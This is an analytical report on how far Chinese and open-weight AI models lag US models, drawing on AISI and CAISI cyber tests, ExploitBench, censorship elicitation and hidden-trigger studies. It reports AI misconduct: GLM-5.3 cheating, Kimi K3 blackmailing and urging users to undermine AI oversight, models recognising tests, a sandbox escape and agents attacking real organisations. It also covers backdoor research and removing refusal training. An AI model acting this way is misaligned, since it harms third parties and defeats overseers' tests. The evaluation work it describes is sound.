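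GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and did so at all four levels of difficulty. AISI judged V4 Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, placed V4 Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make its lag anything from five to eight months. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", usually averaging ten runs per model. The network has about 20 computers, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The strongest closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, nearly completed the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight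 models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models for cyber tasks even at release. V4 Pro's lag on this test must therefore be more than seven months. AISI's main finding, that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, fits GLM-5.2 well but understates V4 Pro's lag.

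AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. A model may stall because it can't carry out the next step of the attack or because it loses track of a long plan. The simulated networks have no defenders who respond to an intrusion, so even a completed attack does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from 2025 showed a lag of 6 to 10 months. The narrowing to 4 to 7 months is important if it continues, but it is based on two models, and only GLM-5.2 supports it on the network test. A single unusually good release could also produce this narrowing.

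### Why the estimates differ

The measured lag can depend on which abilities are tested. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, published on 17 July 2026, CAISI matched the model's overall ability with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On the cyber tests alone, the closest match was Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The four-month figure agrees with AISI's result on narrow tasks, which is reassuring because the two institutes used different tests.

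Even so, GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models in cyber ability. ExploitBench tests how well models develop attacks on browser software. It has 16 achievements for each flaw, from crashing the software to running the attacker's own code. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of them, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. Defenders had those two models in April, so GLM-5.2 had not yet ended their head start.

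Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was better at coding than Opus 4.7 but worse than Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed, again because of PortBench, on which GLM-5.2 scored 42% and the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

Part of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may come from a change in the set of tests between the two CAISI reports. In July CAISI added ExploitBench and left out ARC-AGI-2, one of the two held-out tests on which V4 Pro had done badly. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on every test given to both except CTF-Archive, yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 with one from December.

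Testers also have to decide how long a model may work. CAISI allowed one million tokens for a PortBench or CTF-Archive task, counting each token the model read as a fraction of a token it wrote. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each of five attempts. A larger allowance can help a model that reaches the right answer slowly. It seems to have made little difference to AISI's results, since the closest American matches stayed the same when AISI allowed 50 million tokens and used all 96 of its tasks.

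AISI compared the models using equal numbers of tokens, but the price of those tokens varies widely. AISI calculated that a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. If repeated attempts help at all, a comparison at equal cost would show a smaller lag than AISI reported.

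Finally, AISI put little effort into elicitation. It made no special adjustments for the open-weight models and said it had probably underestimated their full ability slightly. A criminal group that spent weeks adapting GLM-5.2 to a particular kind of attack might get better results than AISI did. This is another reason defenders should probably plan for the lower end of the range.

### Objections to CAISI's method

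The most awkward feature of CAISI's case is its reliance on PortBench, a test that nobody else can check because CAISI keeps its tasks secret. PortBench accounts for much of the gap between V4 Pro and the American models in software engineering. In May CAISI promised to publish a detailed description later, but its July report still gave only a short one. A critic who suspects CAISI of favouring American companies cannot find out whether the tasks suit those companies' models.

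CAISI has good reason to keep the PortBench tasks secret, since developers could train on them if they were published. But secrecy may not protect the test equally for both countries' models. CAISI reaches only the American models through cloud services, so the tasks leave its control only when it tests those models. Nobody has shown that OpenAI or Anthropic has trained on them, but if the tasks did leak, American models would be the ones likely to benefit.

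ARC-AGI-2 partly addresses this objection, because CAISI didn't write it, and GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro rank in the same order on it as on PortBench. An outside organisation maintains the questions and can run them on the same models, so it is unfortunate that CAISI left the test out in July.

Critics can also object that CAISI could have picked the tests that made DeepSeek look worst. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which addresses the concern that it discarded tests after seeing the scores, but the original selection could still have been unfair. CAISI alone chose the five domains and weighted them equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test in its table, affected V4 Pro's score much more than any one mathematics contest did. CAISI did not repeat the advance commitment in its GLM-5.2 report.

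The choice of American models is also open to dispute. CAISI's chart for V4 Pro included only publicly released models, but its GLM-5.2 results included Mythos Preview, which most people could not use. A company choosing a product has no reason to consider a model it can't buy, but a government preparing for attacks needs to know about the strongest model anywhere. Including Mythos Preview makes the Chinese models look further behind in points, but it doesn't change the match between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2.

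Estimates from outside government suggest that CAISI's figure of eight months was roughly right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap varied between 4 and 14 months, so a tester could accurately report either figure depending on the date.

Epoch AI also compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Since January 2026, the open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. The lag can still be only four months because Epoch measures it as the time since a closed model first had the same score. When closed models suddenly improve, the gap in points widens at once, but the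 lag grows only as time passes.

### Estimates since July 2026

Moonshot AI's launch of Kimi K3 in July led some observers to conclude that the lag had almost disappeared. The model beat the leading American ones on certain benchmarks, including a ranking for website code. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But thezvi put the lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six, and thought that Kimi K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it performed significantly below the newest leading models on cyber tasks.

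Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Rankings are a poor guide to the lag, because they can overstate or understate it. The fall of six places may only mean that several American companies released slightly better models in the same few weeks.

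The disagreement over GLM-5.3 is more important. CAISI estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by around four months in cyber ability, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. On Epoch AI's separate index of cyber ability, GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

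The difference of two or three months between the estimates matters because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their large jump in cyber ability in April 2026, four months before GLM-5.3's release. If both estimates count from that release, CAISI's four-month estimate implies that people can now download a model with close to the April abilities. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months implies that they can't yet, because it matches GLM-5.3 with US models from January or February.

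Anthropic's tests support the more worrying answer. The Straits Times reported that GLM-5.3 developed working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. As a competitor, Anthropic has a reason to understate GLM-5.3's ability, but it also has a reason to overstate it, because a strong result supports its earlier prediction that abilities like those of Mythos would spread.

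Irregular's results are less alarming. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios. According to Pogorelec, Irregular first saw similar progress among closed models with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.3 may therefore be close to the best closed models at building a single attack but further behind at combining many steps. AISI found the same pattern for GLM-5.2.

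Other estimates from the autumn seem to contradict each other. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, down from 9% in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. This figure comes from LiveBench, a benchmark on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the Anthropic model 83.4. On Artificial Analysis' index in late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Neither gap translates directly into months. The LiveBench result is an especially poor measure of the gap on the hardest tasks, because models that score above 80% on a test can get similar marks despite large differences in ability. Artificial Analysis had also changed its method a few weeks before the November scores, which moved Chinese models down slightly.

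Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months. The reasons included tighter American rules on Asian data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, and better protection against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September, US security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale, though several of China's leading AI companies deny that they owe their progress to it.

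The nine-month lag is a forecast, and nobody has yet measured a lag that long for a Chinese model released this autumn. Tom's Hardware supported the forecast partly with Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months, which it described as a gap in intelligence, but the figure covers only cyber ability. The chip shortage could still give defenders more time by delaying releases, because attackers cannot download a model until its developer publishes the weights. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because of the shortage.

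## What downloaded weights do not show

Testers who download a model's weights have a fixed copy that they can query in private, examine from the inside and train further. In 2026, researchers used this access to recover facts that Chinese models withhold.

The weights are only part of what a developer has. The same weights can also give quite different results depending on how someone runs them and what the prompts mention.

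### Recovering facts that a model withholds

Some Chinese models give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) investigates whether such models lack the facts or withhold them. The work mainly uses two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

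The researchers had an AI model write 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects and kept the 100 on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate. They used ten of these to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test. To mark the answers, they extracted more than 1,500 facts from the responses of GPT-4.1-mini, an American model, and had a Google model check them. Each Qwen model answered every question ten times. A fact counted as recovered if the model stated it correctly more often than contradicting it.

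Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's answers included 26% of the facts without any special treatment. After the researchers trained it on general examples of honesty, such as an assistant admitting that it had deceived someone, its answers included 73%. The examples had nothing to do with the sensitive subjects, so the facts must already have been in the model.

Simpler methods also worked. The researchers put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt, or dropped the chat format and let the model continue a piece of text. Both methods made three much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, more truthful. Because of those models' size, the team did not try further training on them. Size is a common obstacle to testing open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. Many independent testers can therefore download it but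 can't run it.

Casademunt and colleagues also read the models' activations. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, on 306 pairs of examples in which an instruction told the model to be either accurate or inaccurate. The probe could distinguish many true answers from false ones on the censored subjects. Reading the activations took less computation than a much simpler method, but it detected lies no more accurately. That method was to show the model its own answer as if another model had written it and ask whether the answer was accurate.

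The 26% figure does not measure how truthful the model is in general, because the researchers chose questions that Qwen models answer badly. None of the methods eliminated false answers, so testers who use them can't be sure they have found all the information the model contains.

Counting refusals isn't enough to measure censorship, because the count misses false answers. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's R1, put the same 10,030 prompts to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which clearly refused only 13 of them. By that count QwQ-32B looks almost uncensored, but Alibaba's later Qwen3 models often answered with falsehoods.

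### Refusals that users can remove

Further training can also remove behaviour that a developer wanted to keep. Casademunt and colleagues found that even training on Alpaca, a standard set of chat examples, made the Qwen models more truthful, possibly because it undid some of their censorship training. A company that trains a downloaded model for its own purposes might unintentionally weaken the model's safety training in the same way.

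According to AISI, people can also deliberately reverse refusal training, often with little effort. CAISI left every model's refusal training intact in its July 2026 tests, so the models could be misused more than its refusal rates suggest.

### What stays with the developer

Without the training data, testers may not be able to tell whether a model solved a public task or remembered the answer, though new questions can reduce this problem. It is much harder to find out whether someone planted harmful examples in the data, because testers would have to guess what behaviour the examples were meant to produce.

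Testers also can't see what the developer rewarded during training. Irregular caught GLM-5.3 cheating to reach correct answers. Z.ai's training may have rewarded correct answers regardless of how the model got them, and if so, the model would probably cheat in other kinds of work too. A tester with the weights could look for more cheating, but the weights don't include the rules Z.ai used to score the model.

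Earlier checkpoints, the copies a developer saves during training, would help to explain where a behaviour came from. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of models that recognise when someone is testing them, examined six open-weight models, including two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. To see how each stage of training affected this awareness, the study used four checkpoints of Olmo 3, an American model whose developer publishes them. Without such checkpoints, a tester who finds that a Chinese model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use can't tell which stage of training caused the difference.

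Tests of downloaded weights don't cover the developer's hosted product, which may filter answers and store conversations. CAISI warned that results from Z.ai's or DeepSeek's API might differ from its own, and AISI also avoided the developers' services when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These tests don't show whether DeepSeek's app would block a dangerous request from a school pupil, or who can read what government staff type into it.

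Monitoring for misuse is even harder to assess, because it may not affect the answers a tester receives. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) described sending questions from a test of hazardous biological knowledge through the API of OpenAI, an American company. OpenAI later revoked his access for prohibited biological use, but he found no sign in his logs that this monitoring had blocked or shortened any answer. Scoring the answers alone would not have revealed the safeguard. The weights of a Chinese model give even less information about whether its developer would notice a customer planning an attack.

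A developer may also have stronger models than the ones it has published. GLM-5.3, for example, already existed while outsiders could download only its predecessor. Estimates of China's lag are based on models that outsiders can test. If a company there withheld its best model, China would appear further behind than it was, and foreign governments could be unprepared for what that model could do.

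Outsiders can't tell from downloaded weights how a company uses its models internally, including whether the models write code for their successors, what systems they can reach, and who checks their work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the danger came from what the agents were doing on OpenAI's behalf. If a Chinese company had a similar incident, nobody could discover it by examining the weights the company later published.

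Better tests of the weights, such as ones that use new questions, could partly make up for not having the training data. They would not show what monitoring the company does, what models it has not released or how it uses its models internally. Outsiders can learn these things only if the company discloses them, an insider reports them or a government inspects the company.

### How the same weights give different scores

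A tester who has fixed the version of a model still has to choose the prompt, the settings and how far to compress the weights. Z.ai's mathematics prompt only asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a percentage for the model's confidence, but GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without the prompt. With it, GLM-5.2 was less than two points behind GPT-5.5 on each of the three contests. A tester who left out the prompt might have reported a substantial American lead in mathematics.

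CAISI's scores on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers' scores. CAISI thinks the likely reasons are its instructions to the models, the software that connects them to their tools, and the number of tokens it lets them use. These differences matter less when CAISI compares models it has tested itself, but they make it misleading to compare CAISI's score for a Chinese model with another organisation's score for an American one.

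A poor choice of settings can make a model look safer than it is. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) had seven models write code and used automated tools to look for security flaws. They limited each response to 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek R1 produced code for only 43% of the prompts, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS returned nothing. Both are reasoning models, so they may have used up their tokens before reaching an answer, though the researchers describe R1 as prone to abstaining. The tools flagged 1.8% of R1's programs, compared with 11.6 to 16.1% for the models that always produced code. R1 therefore had the best security record in the study, but possibly only because it produced no code for most prompts.

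Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 found much larger differences. He tested the model through the filtered service of its developer, Moonshot AI, and then used the official weights on servers belonging to another company, Together. When a scenario gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, it did so in 4% of runs on Moonshot's service and in 22 to 26% on Together's, depending on how he judged the answers. In another test, the model tried to persuade users to undermine human control of AI 7% of the time on Moonshot's service and 95% of the time on Together's.

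These figures don't show how much of the increase came from removing Moonshot's filter, because Agarwal also turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning on Together's servers. His evidence about the filter is clearer for harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Moonshot's service failed to answer 70% of these, mostly by returning an empty response, while the weights on Together's servers refused 4%. Agarwal published the audit himself, and Moonshot had not yet responded to it, so his exact figures need confirmation. They are still a good reason to distrust any single figure for how often Kimi K3 misbehaves.

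Compression may change which requests a model refuses, but CAISI checked the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 only on science and mathematics. People who run the model on cheaper hardware may compress it further than CAISI did.

### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

A tester can get all the settings right and still miss behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular cue. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows how such behaviour can arise by accident. Earlier research had found that training a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether developers could prevent this by mixing plenty of harmless examples into the training data.

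Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. The model gave harmful answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22% when the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The format's resemblance to the insecure training examples was enough to bring the behaviour back. A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples also still gave harmful answers to prompts with coding cues. The researchers found the effect of mixed training data in DeepSeek-V3.1 as well.

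Dubiński and colleagues created these models deliberately and describe their experiments as small-scale and artificial. The experiments show that a model can pass a standard safety test and still have such a trigger, but they don't show that any model released by a Chinese company has one.

Even a large test can miss a rare cue. If one ordinary prompt in 10,000 contains the cue, a test with 1,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of including it. The cues in this study came from the training data, so a tester who could read that data would have a much better idea of what to try.

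A test can itself act as a cue, if the model recognises it and behaves differently. Agarwal read 100 of Kimi K3's responses, and in every one the model stated that it was being tested. In 53 it named Anthropic, whose researchers had published the scenarios he was using. With the weights on Together's servers, the model recognised the blackmail scenario in 91% of runs but still resorted to blackmail in about a quarter of them. When a model does behave well after recognising a test, the tester can't be sure that it would do the same in real use.

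Access to the weights offers a partial remedy. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared activations during evaluations with those during natural conversations, and found a direction in the activations that is associated with being tested. A tester can add α · c to the activations as the model works, where c is that direction scaled to the typical size of the model's activations and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from treating the prompt as a test. The tester can then check whether the model's behaviour changes, which would be impossible through an ordinary API. The method works only for a cue that the tester already suspects.

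### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

The best-known claim of a hidden trigger in a Chinese model comes from the American security company CrowdStrike. The company reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. CrowdStrike ran the full R1 model directly so that filters on DeepSeek's app or API couldn't affect the results.

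The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of an instruction to the model. The plain version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a customer, such as a financial institution, and a place or group, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs". None of these details was relevant to the task. The researchers sent every combination five times, or 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model rated the security of the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). This second model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 responses that a person also rated.

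R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the instruction contained no added details. Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open-source model in the same test. When the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike described this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%, or eight percentage points.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 planned the task in detail in its reasoning, then refused in one sentence. No outside filter was involved, so the refusal must have come from the weights. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reported a similar pattern in R1's answers to political questions. On nearly all of the 99 most censored subjects, R1's reasoning contained more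 sensitive keywords than its final answer did. This is weaker evidence, because a model often repeats the question while it reasons.

The finding about insecure code is less certain than the one about refusals. CrowdStrike sent 250 prompts for each version of the instruction, so the difference between 19% and 27.2% is about 20 responses. If the responses were independent, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison. The company compared 120 versions with the plain one, so chance alone would produce about three or four such differences. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet had statistically significant effects, but it did not publish the rates for most versions or say whether it had allowed for the number of comparisons.

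The comparison also changed both the type of customer and the place at once. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* covered earlier figures from the same research, which CrowdStrike had given to the Washington Post. In those figures, 22.8% of R1's code for an industrial control system was flawed when the prompt named no sensitive group, compared with 42.1% when it named the Islamic State. If the 22.8% rate also applies to the later study, mentioning Tibet added only between four and five percentage points.

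Researchers in a training programme for AI safety tried four approaches to reproducing the result, and the triggers made no noticeable difference in any of them. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by the LessWrong user gersonkroiz, describes the tests. The team first copied CrowdStrike's method with two of its triggers, using 20 tasks and five responses to each. It then replaced the five-point rating with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. It also checked whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general, and finally ran 282 tasks from an existing security benchmark that uses automated tools instead of an AI judge.

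This does not clearly refute CrowdStrike's finding. With only 100 responses per trigger, the first attempt had about a three in ten chance of detecting an effect as large as the one CrowdStrike reported. Its judge also rated 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without a trigger, so the rate had little room to rise. The benchmark with 282 tasks had a better chance of detecting the effect, perhaps two in three, but automated tools can miss flaws. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran checked by hand 90 programs from categories in which their tools had found nothing, and 24 were vulnerable.

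The two teams' results differ more sharply on refusals. In one set of programming problems, gersonkroiz told R1 that it worked for a company that promoted Falun Gong. R1 solved the problems normally and started to refuse only when the prompt called Falun Gong a terrorist group. If CrowdStrike's 45% refusal rate applied to prompts without that label, even a small test should have produced some refusals. Differences in the tasks may explain the discrepancy, and gersonkroiz notes that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method.

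If the effect on code is real, the most alarming of several possible explanations is that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage the Chinese government's opponents. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. Sabotage that affects fewer than one program in ten would also be rather ineffective, and open refusals would draw attention to it. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Washington Post that people had worried about this kind of behaviour "largely without evidence".

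CrowdStrike suggests that R1 learned the behaviour by accident. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training to meet them may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which might then have affected its code. The large effect for the Islamic State fits this explanation, since a model could learn to associate that group with harm from almost any training data. But CrowdStrike found that a smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, often showed even stronger biases in its code. Casademunt and colleagues found that this smaller model gives false political answers much less often than R1. If political training caused the insecure code, the less censored model should show a weaker effect.

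The Washington Post also suggested that R1's training data may have contained fewer examples of good code associated with Tibet than with the United States. *SecDrift* provides some indirect evidence on this. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran changed the industry mentioned in their prompts, for example to healthcare or nuclear power, and found no significant effect on security. This suggests that irrelevant details don't generally make code worse, but the study did not vary the place named in the prompts and included relatively little code from R1.

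Anyone with the hardware to run R1 could test the regional explanation by naming, in a prompt, a small country with no particular importance in Chinese politics. CrowdStrike's list had no such country, only the United States, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet and the South China Sea. The accidental association would be harder to confirm, because researchers would need DeepSeek's training data or a checkpoint from before R1's political training.

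## Testing a model on its developer's servers

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 through its own apps and API on 16 July 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* to release the weights by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI tested the model before then and published their results on 23 July. Their main finding was clear, but they ran far fewer tests than they had on GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone could download.

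### The joint assessment

UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's public benchmark of attacks on browser software. The final and most serious step in each task is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76% for the leading US models. It never achieved arbitrary code execution on the 41 tasks, while the US models did so on an average of 20. If K3 could complete this final step on more than about 7% of such tasks, it would probably have succeeded on at least one of the 41.

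K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain. CAISI had reported a score of 21% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark six days earlier, so a model's score can apparently change by a few points between tests.

The institutes also had K3 attack "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, so the other nine averaged about 15 steps. The two most reliable US models completed it in six and seven of ten runs. K3's one success shows that it can complete the attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it a way in.

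*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) describes the American models behind the 76% average as unnamed. Without their names and release dates, readers can't work out how many months Kimi K3 lags behind them.

The institutes also placed K3 on CAISI's scale of overall cyber ability, but they had to estimate its position from ExploitBench alone. They used more tasks, covering more kinds of cyber work, for every other model on the chart, so K3's score had a wider margin of error. Adding UK AISI's 70 narrow cyber tasks would have reduced that margin by roughly 40%, assuming those tasks were as informative as ExploitBench's.

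A margin of error also doesn't cover the possibility that K3 is unusually bad at this one kind of task. The Decoder suggested why it might be. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so those answers would have taught K3 a lot about ordinary programming and little about exploits. This is speculation, but if it is right, ExploitBench probably understates K3's ability at other cyber tasks.

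The assessment covered only cyber. CAISI had also tested GLM-5.2 on hijacking, jailbreaks and sensitive biology, and in 2025 it had tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship. K3 was stronger than both models, but the institutes published no results for it on these subjects.

### Who hosted Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI said they ran a limited selection of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They did not name the host or explain the difficulty.

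Moonshot is the most likely host, since it offered K3 only through its own services at launch. But it was also preparing the release with "inference partners", companies that run models for customers, and one of them could have had the weights early. K3's behaviour doesn't settle who hosted it. The institutes reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but when Agarwal tested Moonshot's service, it failed to answer most of his harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones. Either Moonshot's filter did not block exploit work, or the institutes reached K3 through a service without that filter.

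Cost probably wasn't the obstacle. Ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each would use at most a billion tokens. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens, and a tenth of that for input it had already processed, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026). Output cost $15 per million tokens, but an agent usually reads far more than it writes, so the network test would have cost a few thousand dollars at most. Limited capacity is a more plausible obstacle. thezvi described access to K3 in its first days as "spotty" and said this made him less certain than usual about its abilities.

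### After the weights came out

Moonshot released the weights on time. TrendForce's *Kimi K3 Dominates Global Open-Source Models* (2026) dates the release to 27 July, while News Anyway dates it to 26 July. Moonshot also published a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The American companies Together AI and Modal reportedly offered K3 on their own servers from the first day, so even testers without the hardware to run it themselves no longer depended on Moonshot's servers.

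The two institutes updated their assessment on 12 August without describing what they had changed. The main scores match those The Decoder and Shen reported in July. The institutes still base their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone and did not add the tests they had left out.

In its July study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, UK AISI said it intended to test K3 "on this same basis" after the release of the weights. It had already run K3 ten times on "The Last Ones", so the new study would mainly have added the 70 narrow tasks and its other simulated networks. By 25 November, four months after the weights came out, UK AISI had listed no such study among its posts. According to *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say* (Avcioglu, 2026), a private company, Frontier Security, reported in August that K3 had escaped from a UK AISI test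 environment, but this was not the study UK AISI had planned.

UK AISI may have run the tests and kept the results private, as it does with some of its work, or it may have lost interest in K3 once a stronger model was available. The Straits Times reported that NIST had described GLM-5.3, released about a month after K3's weights, as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks to date. UK AISI also spent part of the autumn investigating an incident in which agents in its own cyber tests had targeted real organisations. The only published government results on K3 come from the week when testers had the least access to it.

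Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the same order, serving it from 24 October and promising the weights by 4 November. Maier pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that nobody outside the company could check its figures in the meantime. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on 5 November.

Outsiders can use the weights to check some of Moonshot's claims, but not how much it reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Moonshot said that it had removed cyber-related material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on an internal cyber benchmark from 90.5% to 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Outsiders can test how well K3.1 Pro attacks software, but they can't compare it with the version that scored 90.5%, because Moonshot did not release that version.

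The published ExploitBench scores are also a poor basis for comparing K3.1 Pro with K3, because they come from different testers. The table in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists 74.7 for K3.1 Pro, more than twice the 32% that the institutes measured for K3. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro is better at cyber tasks than K3, but some of the difference in scores may come from the testers' methods.

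### What the developer controls

A tester who uses the developer's servers loses the privacy of running downloaded weights, and the developer receives more than the test questions. When an AI agent opens a file or runs a command, its software sends the result to the model, which generates the next action. If the model runs on the developer's servers, everything the agent reads goes there too, which could include information about the tester. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for tests. The agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. If the agent had used a model on a rival's servers, the rival could have read all of this in its logs.

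The model can also change during a test. Some changes are harmless and announced in advance. For example, K3 initially used its maximum reasoning effort by default, and Moonshot said it would add lower settings later. To detect an unannounced change, a tester can ask the same questions at the beginning and end of the test and compare the results. This takes many questions, because a model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. A tester who wanted an 80% chance of noticing that the refusal rate had fallen from 30% to 20% would need about 290 questions each time. Even then, the tester would miss a change that affected only kinds of request not included in the questions.

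A hosted service may not use the same model for every answer. Moonshot's comparison tables mark several American models "with fallback", which appears to mean that another model may have answered some of the requests. Moonshot therefore had much the same problem with closed American models that American testers have with Chinese ones. The Israeli security company A Security encountered heavy fallback while testing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through an outside provider, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. It switched to another provider and made all its requests take the same route.

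Filters or usage limits can cause empty answers. Testers will underestimate the model's ability if they count every empty answer as a failure, and overestimate its safety if they count them all as refusals.

Models are also getting better at recognising tests. In June 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing an evaluation to nearly the American level within a few months. Models run from downloaded weights can also recognise tests, but a tester who has the weights can look for this in the activations. The Beijing safety group Fangcun AI could not do so in October because it used DeepSeek's public API. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, in The Straits Times, reported that the group could only warn that the model often seemed to know it was in a test.

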